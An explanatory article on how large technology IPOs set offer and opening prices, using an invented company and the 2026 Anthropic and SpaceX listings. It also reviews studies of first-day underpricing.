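# Stock market listings of large technology firms as precedent for valuing AI developers

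## How a private company acquires a public price

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. The shares usually start trading on a stock exchange immediately afterwards. Trades open to anyone with a brokerage account then determine the company's value, which was previously based on prices agreed privately between its managers and a small group of investors. For the largest technology companies, the private and public valuations can differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. Interest in that difference grew in 2026, when the rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

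### The price set in a funding round

A private company raises money in funding rounds, which investors label by letter (Series A, Series B and so on). In each round it creates and sells new shares, mostly to venture capital funds and other professional investors, at a negotiated price per share. The valuation reported in headlines is that price multiplied by the total number of shares in the company, including the great majority that nobody bought or sold in the round.

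Northmere, an invented software company, raises $2 billion in its latest round by selling 50 million new shares at $40 each. It then has 500 million shares, counting those it has promised to its staff, and multiplying them by $40 gives a valuation of $20 billion. Investors call this figure "post-money" because it includes the $2 billion of new cash; the "pre-money" figure is $18 billion. The post-money figure is Northmere's last private valuation, although the new investors paid for only a tenth of the company. *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and Hu, 2026), from the data company PitchBook, gives a median stake of 10.1% for US rounds at Series D or later in 2025, so a tenth is ordinary. The calculation also treats all shares as equal, although the new ones are usually preferred shares with rights that ordinary shares lack.

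Few people may buy shares in private companies. A company that sells shares in the United States must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, unless an exemption applies, and many of the exemptions restrict the sale wholly or mainly to "accredited investors". For individuals, the main tests in the SEC's *Accredited Investors* (2024) are a net worth above $1 million, not counting the home, or an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years. Certain professional licenses also qualify. SEC staff warn in a bulletin that sellers do not have to give accredited investors the disclosures required in a registered offering. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comment on also admitting people who pass an exam or hold credentials such as an accountant's license.

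Between funding rounds, founders, employees and early investors sometimes sell shares they already own, which is called a secondary sale. The law firm Fox Rothschild says the price is privately negotiated and often benchmarked to the latest funding round, so it is often not an independent check on the valuation. The company can usually block the sale. Anthropic (2026), while still private, warned that any transfer of its stock without its board's approval was void. Most startups have a similar rule for common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026).

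Such sales are small relative to the value of the companies. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026) estimates that investors traded about $107 billion of US venture-backed shares directly in the year to June 2026. Stanford and colleagues counted 857 US "unicorns", private companies valued at $1 billion or more, with a combined valuation of $4.7 trillion at the end of 2025. These figures imply that roughly 2% of the value changed hands in a year. That share may be too high, because only $29.7 billion of the estimate comes from trades and tender offers that Zheng and Wilkins could trace. The rest comes from a model of how much holders of various ages were likely to sell. Trading is also concentrated in a few companies, with five making up half the value traded on Hiive, one of the main platforms, in the second quarter of 2026.

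Private companies' shares trade so little that a valuation can stand for years after the conditions that justified it have changed. Stanford and colleagues found that the average unicorn's valuation was more than two and a half years old. The leading AI developers are exceptions because they have raised money often. Anthropic's last private valuation, $965 billion, was less than six months old when the company listed.

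### From confidential filing to first close

An IPO begins when the company confidentially sends a draft registration statement, normally on Form S-1, to the SEC, whose staff send back comments in private. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted its draft on June 1 and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The staff check whether the disclosures meet the rules, but the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* stresses that they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying.

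The company must then publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the series of presentations to large investors. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) gives this timetable, and the law firm WSGR confirms that the looser filing procedures of March 2025 did not change it. Most of the registration statement is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks and, for a large company, contains three years of audited accounts. Many outsiders first see reliable figures at this point, so some of the later change in price may be a response to this new information.

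The preliminary prospectus also gives the number of shares on offer and an expected price range, as Fidelity's *Investing in IPOs and other equity new issue offerings* explains. Northmere offers 50 million new shares at $44 to $48. During the road show, its underwriters, the investment banks that manage the sale, ask clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, a process called bookbuilding. Once the SEC has declared the registration effective, the company can sell the shares at a final price, called the offer price.

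The company and its underwriters have different incentives when they settle that price. A higher price raises more cash for the company and increases the underwriters' fee, which is typically a percentage of it. But the underwriters also have to sell every share, to clients who want a low price and whose business they will want again. The SEC staff call the outcome a "negotiated estimate" of the company's value. Because Northmere's orders are strong, it settles on $50, above its range.

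Most of the shares go to institutions and wealthy clients of the underwriters, who pay the offer price before trading starts. Other investors generally have to wait and buy on the exchange, where an auction sets the opening price. The official closing price that afternoon is the first close. (In a direct listing, existing shares start trading with no offer price set by banks, and one of the steps drops out.)

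Only some of the company's shares can be traded that day. Founders, staff and early investors have usually signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for typically 180 days. The float, meaning the shares that can be traded, therefore consists at first of little more than the shares sold in the IPO. At Northmere that is 50 million of 470 million issued shares, or 11%. SEC staff warn that such a limited supply can sharply raise the price of a share in high demand. They also warn that underwriters may buy shares in the first days to support the price, which may drop when that support stops or the lock-up ends. Like the funding round, the first close values the whole company from trades in about a tenth of it. This is a good reason to look also at a later price, from after insiders became free to sell.

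### The successive prices and how the changes combine

Suppose that Northmere's shares open at $65, close the first day at $60 and stand at $45 six months later.

| Price | Per share | Change from the price before | Change from the last funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last funding round | $40 | | |
| Offer price | $50 | +25% | +25% |
| Opening price | $65 | +30% | +62.5% |
| First close | $60 | −7.7% | +50% |
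| Six months after listing | $45 | −25% | +12.5% |

The changes multiply, so the gain over the whole path is 12.5% (1.25 × 1.30 × 0.923 × 0.75 = 1.125). Adding the percentages would wrongly give 22%, and the error grows with the size of the swings. A 25% rise at the offer followed by a 25% fall leaves the price about 6% below its starting point, because 1.25 × 0.75 is about 0.94.

News reports mostly quote the first-day return, the change from the offer price to the first close. For Northmere it is 20%. Only the clients who received shares in the offering earned it, and the company in effect gave up $500 million by selling 50 million shares at $10 below the closing price. Six months on, returns depend on what each investor paid. Those clients are down 10% if they kept their shares, someone who bought at the opening price has lost 31%, and the investors in the last private round are still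 ahead.

### One share price, two company values

Comparing whole-company values is harder than comparing share prices, because people count the shares differently. Northmere had 420 million issued shares before the IPO and has 470 million after it. It will issue another 80 million as staff exercise their options and receive stock awards. At the first close of $60, the company's basic value, which counts only the 470 million issued shares, is $28.2 billion. Its fully diluted value, which counts all 550 million, is $33 billion.

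At the offer price, Northmere has a basic value of $23.5 billion and a fully diluted value of $27.5 billion. Compared with the last private valuation of $20 billion, these are apparent rises of 17.5% and 37.5%, but the share price rose by 25%. The basic figure understates the rise because it leaves out the 80 million staff shares that the private valuation included. The fully diluted figure overstates it because it includes the $2.5 billion in cash that new shareholders have just paid in. Comparing share prices, adjusted for any stock split, avoids both errors.

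Two reported values for the same company can differ because they count different shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gave a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. A day later, with the shares up 17% at $97, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gave a value about $200 billion lower. Since the share price had risen, the lower figure must leave out shares that the higher one includes.

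### Price and sales

To judge whether a company's value is high, investors need to compare it with the size of the business. Many young technology companies have little or no profit, so investors usually use revenue. The price-to-sales multiple is company value divided by annual revenue. If Northmere has annual revenue of $1.1 billion, its fully diluted value at the first close is 30 times sales. Suppose comparable listed companies trade at 10 times sales.

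Buyers who pay 30 times sales are counting on faster growth than the peers will have, or on more profit from each dollar of sales. If Northmere has matured after five years and trades at 10 times sales like the others, its revenue must have tripled for the company to be worth the same $33 billion. That takes growth of about 25% a year and leaves shareholders with no return. If they want 10% a year, revenue has to grow by 37% a year, and by more if the company keeps issuing shares. Growth of 20% a year, which would be fast for most companies, leaves Northmere worth about $27 billion, 17% less than at the first close. A price set at a multiple far above the peers' may be right, but it depends heavily on a growth rate that nobody can yet observe.

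The valuation multiple also depends on how revenue is measured. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reported run-rate revenue of $47 billion in late May 2026, which puts the $965 billion valuation at about 20 times sales. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate was only $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its actual sales over the previous twelve months were much lower than $47 billion, and the valuation was a much higher multiple of them. Futurum Group also points out that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before deducting its partners' share, which makes its revenue look larger compared with competitors that report net.

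### What a forecaster needs to know

Anyone estimating an AI developer's public value from its last private valuation has to ask which changes along Northmere's path tend to recur, in which direction, and how good the evidence is for each. The evidence is probably better for some changes than for others. Exchanges and prospectuses record the offer price and every price after it, but the change from the last funding round to the offer price is measured from a private valuation that may be years old and that lumps different kinds of share together.

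That change is also hard to interpret. Northmere's offer price was 25% above the share price in its last private round, but if revenue per share had grown by 40% in the meantime, public investors were paying 11% less for each dollar of sales than the private investors had. A general rise or fall in the stock market between the two dates would make the comparison harder still.

Recent listings do not settle whether a company's valuation will rise or fall when it goes public. Stanford and colleagues report that 14 of the 17 unicorns that went public in 2025 did so at a lower valuation than they had received in private rounds, but Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Bankers at Morgan Stanley, writing in the same PitchBook report, trace the 2025 shortfalls to peak private rounds roughly five years earlier, whereas Anthropic's last round dated from the same spring.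 The age of the private valuation may therefore matter as much as anything about the company. Even a dependable average would leave a wide margin around any single listing, especially for companies many times larger than nearly all of those in the historical record.

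## How the offer price and the first trade are set

A US technology IPO usually goes from its last investor meeting to its first trade in about a day. The banks stop taking orders in the afternoon, agree on the offer price with the company after the market closes, and tell their clients that night or early the next morning how many shares each will receive. Trading starts later that morning. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on a Wednesday and that they opened at $111.50 the next day.

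### Building the book

During the road show, some institutions order a fixed number of shares at whatever price the company sets. Others set a limit, such as 1 million shares at up to $49, or submit a scale with larger amounts at lower prices. The banks combine the orders into one list, called the book, which shows how many shares investors say they would buy at each price. By the last afternoon, the book for Northmere's 50 million shares shows demand for 320 million at $48 (the top of its range), 250 million at $50 and 110 million at $55.

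At $55, investors have ordered twice as many shares as Northmere is selling. The banks discount these orders heavily, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order ask for more than they want. A fund that wants 1 million shares and expects to receive a third of its order asks for 3 million. If every fund does this, the 250 million shares ordered at $50 represent real demand for about 83 million, and an offering that looks five times subscribed is subscribed 1.7 times. Padding an order also carries little risk, because the investor can withdraw it until the SEC declares the registration effective. Before then, an order is only an indication of interest.

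The main risk of padding an order is that the offering proves unpopular and the fund receives all 3 million shares. Investors therefore pad their orders most when they expect strong demand, and cut them when they hear that demand is weak. This means reports of heavy oversubscription exaggerate the difference between popular and unpopular offerings and are a poor guide to how far the shares will rise.

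Banks can partly judge which orders are real from what a client did in earlier offerings, how much it owns of similar companies and whether its analysts asked detailed questions at the meetings. They also learn more from an order with a price limit than from one without, because the investor has had to put a value on the company. In Northmere's book, 56% of the demand at $50 disappears at $55, which suggests that many investors value the shares at no more than the low $50s.

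The company can respond to a strong book by raising its price range, offering more shares, or both, and to a weak one by cutting the range or postponing the sale. It can also leave the range alone and set a final price outside it, although a large departure may require a new filing and a delay. Northmere's offer price of $50 is $2 above its range. Anthropic's offer price was 6% above the top of its $70 to $78 range and 12% above the middle. Outsiders cannot see the book, so the move from the middle of the range to the offer price is one of the few public signs of its strength. Even when the book is strong, the banks usually set the offer price below the highest price at which they could sell every share, partly to reward investors who revealed what they were willing to pay.

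### Who gets the shares

The underwriters then divide up the shares, usually after consulting the company. Industry rules restrict purchases by brokers' own staff and stop banks from using shares to win business from other companies' executives, but the banks do not have to fill all orders in the same proportion. They tend to favor large funds they expect to hold the shares for years, and to give less to investors they suspect will sell immediately.

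Northmere's underwriters allocate 57.5 million shares, 15% more than the company is issuing for now. The extra shares will allow them to support the price later. Clients ordered 250 million shares at $50, so the average order is 23% filled. The fund that asked for 3 million shares but wanted 1 million receives 690,000 if it gets the average. To get the other 310,000, it has to buy on the exchange at the market price.

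Individuals can receive shares at the offer price only if their broker has an allocation to pass on. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), or about $16 billion at the offer price. The effect of a large retail allocation on the opening price is hard to predict, because it satisfies some people who would otherwise have bid in the auction the next morning but also gives shares to people who may want to sell them that day.

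### The opening auction

A new share begins its first day under a trading halt, which ends with a single auction. Nasdaq calls this auction the Halt Cross, or the IPO Cross when it opens a new listing. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2017) includes Nasdaq's description of the steps. Brokers can enter orders from 4:00 a.m., and the auction takes place no earlier than 10:00 a.m. Before the auction, Nasdaq publishes the likely result during a display-only period of at least 10 minutes, while orders continue to come in. A "pre-launch period" of no fixed length follows, and brokers can enter and cancel orders until the auction begins. These times are from 2017, but a filing by Nasdaq (2026) confirms that the same rule, 4753, still governs the auction.

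Every few seconds, Nasdaq updates three main figures: an indicative price, the number of shares the auction would match at that price, and the imbalance. The indicative price, which Nasdaq calls the current reference price, is the price at which the auction would match the most shares if it took place at that moment. Webull's *How does Auction Crossing NOII Work?* defines the imbalance as the shares that would remain unexecuted at that price. A buy imbalance of 500,000 means that buyers want 500,000 more shares at the indicative price than sellers are offering.

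Sometimes there is no indicative price to publish. Some traders enter market orders, which are orders to buy or sell at any price. If market orders to buy exceed all the shares on offer, no price is high enough to fill them all, and under the rule text filed by Nasdaq (2019), the message then omits the price. The auction cannot take place until more sellers come forward.

The indicative price can change a lot before the auction, because traders see it and change their orders. At 9:50 a.m. on Anthropic's first day, the indicative price was $99.60, according to a social media post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic opens 20% above its $83 IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened 12% above that, and 34% above the offer price.

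The underwriter decides when to start. It normally waits until the orders it expects have arrived and the indicative price has settled. It then tells Nasdaq that the share is ready, sees the expected price and gives its approval. Nasdaq's system makes two checks before releasing the share: the auction must fill every market order, and the calculated price must lie within a band around the expected price that the underwriter chose beforehand. If the expected price is $65, the band is 50 cents and late orders push the result to $66, the auction does not go ahead and the waiting period continues. (Software can also fail at this stage, as it did at Facebook's delayed opening in 2012.)

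The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) relies more on human judgment than Nasdaq, where a formula sets the price and the underwriter controls only the timing. The NYSE assigns each stock to a designated market maker, a trading firm that conducts the opening auction and can buy or sell for its own account to reduce an imbalance. The market maker has some discretion over the price. However, according to an NYSE filing published by the SEC, the auction must include all market orders and all limit orders priced better than the auction price. A market maker that opened the stock well below the price that balances the orders would therefore have to supply the missing shares itself. The NYSE was still refining its rule for these auctions in February 2026 (SEC, 2026).

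### A worked auction

Nasdaq's formula first selects the price at which the most shares can be matched. At any given price, the willing buyers are those with market orders or limits at or above that price, and the willing sellers are those with market orders or limits at or below it. The number of shares matched is the smaller of the total these buyers want to buy and the total these sellers want to sell.

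Northmere's order book on the first morning is much simpler than a real one, with limit orders at only four prices. All quantities are in millions of shares.

| Price | Buy orders with this limit | Sell orders with this limit | Total demand at this price | Total supply at this price | Shares matched | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market orders | 2.0 | 0.5 | | | | |
| $70 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 (sell) |
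| $65 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | **6.5** | 0.5 (buy) |
| $60 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 (buy) |
| $55 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 (buy) |

At $65, buyers want 7 million shares: 2 million in market orders, 1 million with a limit of $70 and 4 million with a limit of $65. Sellers offer 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.5 million, so 6.5 million shares can trade. Fewer shares can trade at any other price, including prices between those in the table, so $65 is the opening price. At $62, for example, buyers want 7 million shares but sellers offer only 3.5 million.

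Everyone in the auction trades at $65, including the buyers who would have paid $70 and the sellers who would have accepted $55. Buyers whose limit is exactly $65 receive 3.5 million of the 4 million shares they want. Nasdaq fills orders by price and then by time, so the last of these buyers to enter their orders generally receive no shares.

If several prices match the same number of shares, the formula picks the one with the smallest imbalance. If the imbalances are also equal, it picks the limit price of the orders that will go partly unfilled. Suppose the only orders are to buy 5 million shares at up to $65 and to sell 4 million at $60 or more. Every price from $60 to $65 matches 4 million shares and leaves buy orders for 1 million unfilled. The auction therefore takes place at the buyers' limit of $65, the price to which they would have bid each other up.

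If the sellers instead offered 5 million shares, nothing would go unfilled and the tie would remain. For an IPO, the final tie-breaker is the price closest to the offer price, as Nasdaq explains in a later SEC notice, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). With an offer price of $50, the auction would take place at $60. Nasdaq uses a different reference for direct listings. In principle, this IPO rule pulls the opening price toward the offer price, but the effect is probably tiny for a large company, whose order book has limit orders at nearly every cent.

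### Why the opening price is fragile

The 6.5 million shares traded in Northmere's opening auction are about 11% of the shares that clients received the night before and 1.4% of all its issued shares. The price set in that auction values the whole company at $30.6 billion.

Many of the buyers in the auction wanted shares at the offer price and received too few or none. Others are individuals who had no access to the offering. The potential sellers are mainly clients who received shares, and many of them want to keep their holding or worry that the underwriters will give them less next time if they sell at once. Lock-ups prevent most insiders from selling, and investors who think the price is too high struggle to short the stock on the first morning because there are few shares to borrow. The opening price therefore reflects the views of enthusiastic buyers much more than those of the average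 investor or shareholder.

If clients had offered another 4 million shares at $60, supply at that price would have risen to 7.5 million shares, and buyers would have taken all of them. At $65, supply would have been 10.5 million but demand only 7 million, so the auction would have matched the most shares at $60. The extra shares, less than 1% of the company's total, would have reduced its value by $2.35 billion.

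Once the auction is over, continuous trading begins. Each new order trades immediately if it meets a standing order at an acceptable price, instead of waiting for a common price. After Northmere's auction at $65, the remaining buy orders are for 500,000 shares at $65, 3 million at $60 and 4 million at $55. The lowest remaining sell order is at $70. A fund that received shares at $50 then takes its profit by selling 1 million at the best prices available. The first 500,000 sell at $65 and the rest at $60, so this one sale lowers the latest price by 8%. In a real market the steps would be much smaller, because there are orders at many more prices and traders keep adding new ones, but the price moves for the same reason.

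Anthropic's shares followed this pattern. They opened at $111.50, slipped to about $107 by midday and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Buyers in the opening auction were down 13% by the end of the day, while clients who had paid the offer price were up 17%. Employees could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Some of the selling may have come from them, and some probably came from clients taking quick profits. The closing price was nearer to the early indication of $99.60 than to the opening price. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the last part of the run-up before the auction did not reflect lasting demand.

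The price can also rise after the opening. SpaceX opened 11% above its offer price in June and closed 19% above it, so buyers at the open gained about 7% that day. New buyers as well as new sellers can arrive during the day, and two listings are too few to show whether the price more often rises or falls.

Nasdaq sets the first day's closing price in another auction, the Closing Cross, which also matches buy and sell orders at a single price. In the last ten minutes before 4:00 p.m., the exchange publishes the expected price and the order imbalance. The closing price has an advantage over the opening price because investors have had several hours to watch the market and change their minds. But the supply of shares is still restricted, and the underwriters may still be supporting the price.

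### The greenshoe

The greenshoe lets underwriters support the price without taking much risk. It is an option to buy additional shares from the company at the offer price, usually for 30 days and for up to 15% of the offering. For Northmere, the maximum is 7.5 million shares.

The underwriters sell these shares to clients at the start, before deciding whether to use the option. This is called over-allotment, and it is why they handed out 57.5 million shares when Northmere was issuing only 50 million. They have received $375 million for the extra 7.5 million shares, which they still have to obtain from somewhere. (They can borrow shares from an existing holder to deliver to clients in the meantime.) How they obtain them depends on the market price. Leaving fees aside, there are two simple cases:

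- **The shares fall to $48.** The underwriters buy 7.5 million on the exchange for $360 million and let the option lapse. They make $15 million, and their buying supports the price. Northmere has sold 50 million shares in total.
- **The shares rise to $60.** Buying them on the exchange would cost $450 million, a loss of $75 million. The underwriters use the option instead and pay Northmere $375 million, so they break even. Northmere has now sold 57.5 million shares and has 477.5 million issued shares instead of 470 million.

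The underwriters can also do both. If the shares fall below $50 in the first week and then recover, they might buy 3 million on the exchange and take the other 4.5 million from Northmere.

Using the option does not add to the shares available to trade, because clients already hold them. All 57.5 million could be traded from the first morning. Buying on the exchange instead takes up to 7.5 million shares out of circulation, more than changed hands in Northmere's opening auction.

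If underwriters expect a weak start, they may sell more shares than the option covers. Suppose they sell another 2 million. They must buy these on the exchange, so they lose $20 million if the price rises to $60. But they also have a reason to buy 9.5 million shares if the price falls, so they can support it for longer.

This buying mostly affects shares that trade close to the offer price. Suppose Northmere's shareholders want to sell 6 million more shares at $50 than other investors will buy. Without support, the price would fall until new buyers appeared or sellers gave up. The underwriters can buy all 6 million shares and hold the price near $50. They have little reason to buy when the shares trade well above that price, and US rules forbid them to place a stabilizing bid above the offer price.

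A first close at or just below the offer price is therefore weak evidence of what the company is worth. If Northmere closes at $50, other investors could value it at $50, or they could value it at $45 while the underwriters' purchases hold the price up. These purchases also turn some first-day losses into returns close to zero, which raises the average first-day return in any large sample. For an offering that closes near its offer price, a better measure is the price after the underwriters have finished buying, usually within about a month. Anthropic and SpaceX closed their first days too far above their offer prices for stabilizing purchases to explain their closing prices.

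## Large-sample studies of the first-day jump

Anthropic's first-day return of 17% and SpaceX's of 19% were close to the long-run US average. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), by the University of Florida finance professor who keeps the standard tables on first-day returns, puts that average at 19.0% for 9,343 US IPOs between 1980 and 2025. The sample leaves out banks, shares priced below $5, shell companies formed to buy other businesses, and foreign companies that list through depositary receipts, such as Alibaba.

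The median return is only 7.0%. A minority of very large jumps pulls the average higher, so the average is a poor guide to a typical listing. Economists call the average jump "underpricing" because the company could apparently have sold its shares for more.

### First-day returns since 1980

| Period | IPOs | Average return | Medians of individual years | Closed below offer price | Closed exactly at offer price |
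|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 2,047 | 7.2% | 0% to 7% | 21.2% | 22.3% |
| 1990–1998 | 3,616 | 14.8% | 4% to 13% | 9.3% | 15.2% |
| 1999–2000 | 856 | 64.6% | 28% and 38% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| 2001–2025 | 2,824 | 19.1% | −2% to 26% | 23.9% | 5.5% |

Average first-day returns have been higher since 2001 than before the dot-com bubble of 1999–2000, but nearly a quarter of companies closed below their offer price on the first day, and in 2023 more than half did.

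Many IPOs in the 1980s closed their first day exactly at the offer price, probably because underwriters were supporting the price. *Underwriter price support and the IPO underpricing puzzle* (1993) found that most IPOs with a first-day return of zero later fell, and argued that support had been hiding losses. Price support matters less for recent listings. If every IPO since 2001 that closed at its offer price had instead closed 10% below it, the average first-day return would be only about half a percentage point lower.

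Technology companies' shares have risen more than others' on their first day of trading, by an average of 31.2% against 12.1%. But 631 of the 3,365 technology IPOs took place in 1999 and 2000, and without them the average is about 20%. The average for the 911 since 2001 is about 25%, but it varies widely from year to year. The 46 technology companies that listed in 2020 rose by an average of 63%, the nine in 2023 fell by 6%, and the 31 in 2025 rose by 33%.

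Ritter's tables do not sort IPOs by offering size, but they contain two rough substitutes, which give different results. In every period, companies with annual sales above $500 million (in 2024 dollars) had the lowest average first-day return. Their average since 2001 is 13.3%. Weighting each IPO by the money it raised gives about 19% for the same years, almost exactly the same as the simple average.

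A few large, very popular offerings by technology companies that were still growing fast help explain the difference. Ritter (2025), in *Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm*, multiplies each company's first-day gain per share by the number of shares it sold. The result, called "money left on the table", is the first-day profit of the investors who paid the offer price. Airbnb, Snowflake and DoorDash left $10.6 billion on the table in 2020, more than a third of that year's total for 165 companies.

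None of these samples says much about offerings the size of Anthropic's. In Ritter's companion tables on technology stocks (2026), the median IPO of any kind since 1980 raised $83 million in 2025 dollars, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised. His list of money left on the table has only three offerings above $10 billion:

- Visa raised $17.9 billion in 2008 and rose 28% on the first day.
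- General Motors raised $15.8 billion in 2010 and rose 4%.
- Rivian, an electric vehicle maker, raised $11.9 billion in 2021 and rose 29%.

Even this short list is biased upward, because it ranks companies by first-day gains in dollars. It leaves out Facebook's $16 billion offering of 2012, in which the shares closed barely above the offer price on the first day.

Hardly any listings have raised more than $20 billion. Alibaba raised $21.8 billion in New York in 2014, according to Fox Business' *SpaceX set a new record for IPOs*, and the $8.3 billion it left on the table implies a first-day return of 38%. Renaissance Capital lists three more in 2026: SpaceX, Anthropic and the chipmaker SK hynix, whose shares already had a public price because they traded in Seoul. S&P Global (2026) puts SpaceX's offering at $86.2 billion, apparently including the greenshoe shares, and calculates that it raised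 more than the year's IPOs combined in 23 of the last 25 full years.

### Why offer prices are low on average

Kevin Rock's 1986 model explains underpricing by the way banks ration shares when orders exceed supply. Beatty and Ritter note in *Investment banking, reputation, and underpricing of IPOs* that most offerings involve such rationing. In Rock's model, well-informed investors order shares only when they are worth more than the offer price. Everyone else therefore receives a small part of their order in good offerings and all of it in bad ones. This creates a "winner's curse," in which getting the shares is a sign that they are worth less than hoped.

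Suppose banks price all offerings at $50, and half turn out to be worth $65 and half $45. The average share gains 10%. An uninformed investor who orders 100 shares in one offering of each kind receives 20 of the good shares and all 100 of the bad ones, gaining $300 on the first and losing $500 on the second. If the banks need such investors, they have to lower the price. At $48.33 the investor only breaks even, although the average first-day return is 14%.

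A direct test of Rock's model has to adjust returns for investors' chance of receiving shares. Barry and Jennings, in *The Opening Price Performance of Initial Public Offerings of Common Stock*, cite such a test by Koh and Walter (1989) as support for the model. Under the model, informed investors should also avoid weak offerings, but Hanley and Wilhelm (1995), in *Evidence on the strategic allocation of initial public offerings*, found that the institutions that capture much of the short-run profit also seem to be expected to buy into less attractive offerings. That looks more like a long-term bargain between banks and their regular clients.

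Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt modeled a bargain of this kind in 1989, treating underpricing as a payment for information. In Northmere's offering, a fund whose analysts think the shares are worth $60 has a reason to keep quiet, because showing enthusiasm will raise the price it pays. If it hides its view, the price stays at $46, the middle of the range, and the bank sells it 50,000 shares, for a gain of $700,000. If it reveals its view, the bank raises the price to $50 and sells it 100,000 shares, for a gain of $1 million. The fund tells the truth because the bank raises the price only part of the way and rewards it with more shares. Northmere receives $4 a share more than if the fund had kept quiet, though still less than the shares are worth.

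The model implies that the offerings with the largest price increases before listing should also jump the most afterwards. Hanley (1993), in *The underpricing of initial public offerings and the partial adjustment phenomenon*, tested this on 1,430 IPOs from January 1983 to September 1987 and found a clear pattern, now known as partial adjustment. It has continued in Ritter's later data:

| Average first-day return | Offer price below range | Within range | Above range |
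|---|---|---|---|
| Hanley, 1983–1987 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 20.7% |
| Ritter, 1990–1998 | 4% | 11% | 31% |
| Ritter, 1999–2000 | 8% | 26% | 122% |
| Ritter, 2001–2019 | 3% | 12% | 38% |
| Ritter, 2020–2025 | 6% | 21% | 51% |

In Hanley's sample, 83% of the companies that priced above their range rose on the first day, compared with 62% of those within it and 33% of those below it. For every 10% by which the offer price exceeded the middle of the range, the first-day return was on average 3.8 percentage points higher. Barry and Jennings found almost the same effect, 3.6 points, in the opening prices of 163 companies. But Hanley's full set of variables explained less than a fifth of the variation in returns, so the pattern predicts average returns much better than those of individual listings.

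Partial adjustment should apply to very large offerings because the leading banks manage them. *IPO Information Aggregation and Underwriter Quality* attributes the effect almost entirely to underwriters with strong reputations. Less reputable banks often left the expected price unchanged.

Paying for information is probably not the whole explanation, however. Bradley and Jordan (2002), in *Partial Adjustment to Public Information and IPO Underpricing*, studied 3,325 IPOs from the 1990s. They could predict 35% to 50% of the variation in underpricing from facts that were public before the offer date, such as changes to the price range and the returns of other recent IPOs. A bank does not need to pay investors for public information. *Partial Adjustment to Public Information in the Pricing of IPOs* tries to reconcile this finding with Benveniste and Spindt's model by adding a public signal that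 changes how much investors must be paid to reveal their private information.

In 2002, Tim Loughran and Ritter offered a psychological explanation for why companies put up with the loss. Northmere's existing shareholders own 420 million shares and had expected them to be worth about $46 each. At the first close of $60, they are $5.9 billion richer than they expected. They learn on the same day that the low offer price cost the company $500 million. Loughran and Ritter argue that people tend to weigh the two pieces of news together, and the gain is so much larger that they do not complain. The banks have given their best clients a profit and can expect business in return.

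This theory also predicts partial adjustment, because owners accept underpricing most readily when the price has already gone up. It also works when the good news is public. If the whole market rises during the road show, owners feel richer and bargain less hard, which fits Bradley and Jordan's result. The evidence does not clearly distinguish between the theories, and all three mechanisms may operate at once.

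Owners of very large companies have a further reason to tolerate a first-day jump. In Ritter's data, companies raised an amount equal to about 15% of their combined value at the first close and left about 3% of that value on the table. Anthropic raised only about 6% of its value and left about $14 billion on the table, or 1% of its value. SpaceX also left about $14 billion. Each sum is larger than the $13.1 billion left by all 90 IPOs in Ritter's 2025 sample combined, but Anthropic's shareholders gave up a smaller part of their company than shareholders usually do.

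### How much of the jump is in the opening price

Most of the first-day return usually occurs by the first trade. Barry and Jennings collected opening prices for 175 operating companies that listed between December 1988 and December 1990. On average the shares opened 7.8% above the offer price and closed 8.7% above it, so about 90% of the gain came at the open. The average return from open to close was 0.9%, less than the cost of trading for most investors, and the median was zero. Companies that opened with a big jump were no more likely than others to keep rising.

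Later work with more listings found somewhat larger gains after the open. *An examination of IPO secondary market returns* reports an average rise of about 2.3% during first-day trading for 2,351 listings between 1993 and 2003. The gains were largest in the bubble years but persisted after them. Prices took about two hours to settle.

How much of the price adjustment happens before trading starts also depends on demand. Aggarwal and Wu, in *Price Discovery from Offer Price to Opening Price of Initial Public Offerings*, find that almost all of it does in "hot" IPOs, compared with about half in "cold" ones. A large offering that prices above its range will usually be hot, so most of its jump should show in the opening price.

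According to *IPO Price Discovery* (2024), the average wait before an IPO's first trade grew from 20 minutes in 2010 to 77 minutes in 2020. Longer waits went with higher opening prices but were unrelated to returns for the rest of the day. The opening auction handled 15.3% of first-day volume (8.3% of the shares offered), compared with about 1% of the day's volume for ordinary listed shares.

Once a share has opened, the opening price is a better starting point for forecasting the first close than any historical average. Much uncertainty remains, though. Anthropic fell 13% after the open and SpaceX rose 7%, both far from the average of 1% or 2%.

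### A base rate for a very large technology offering

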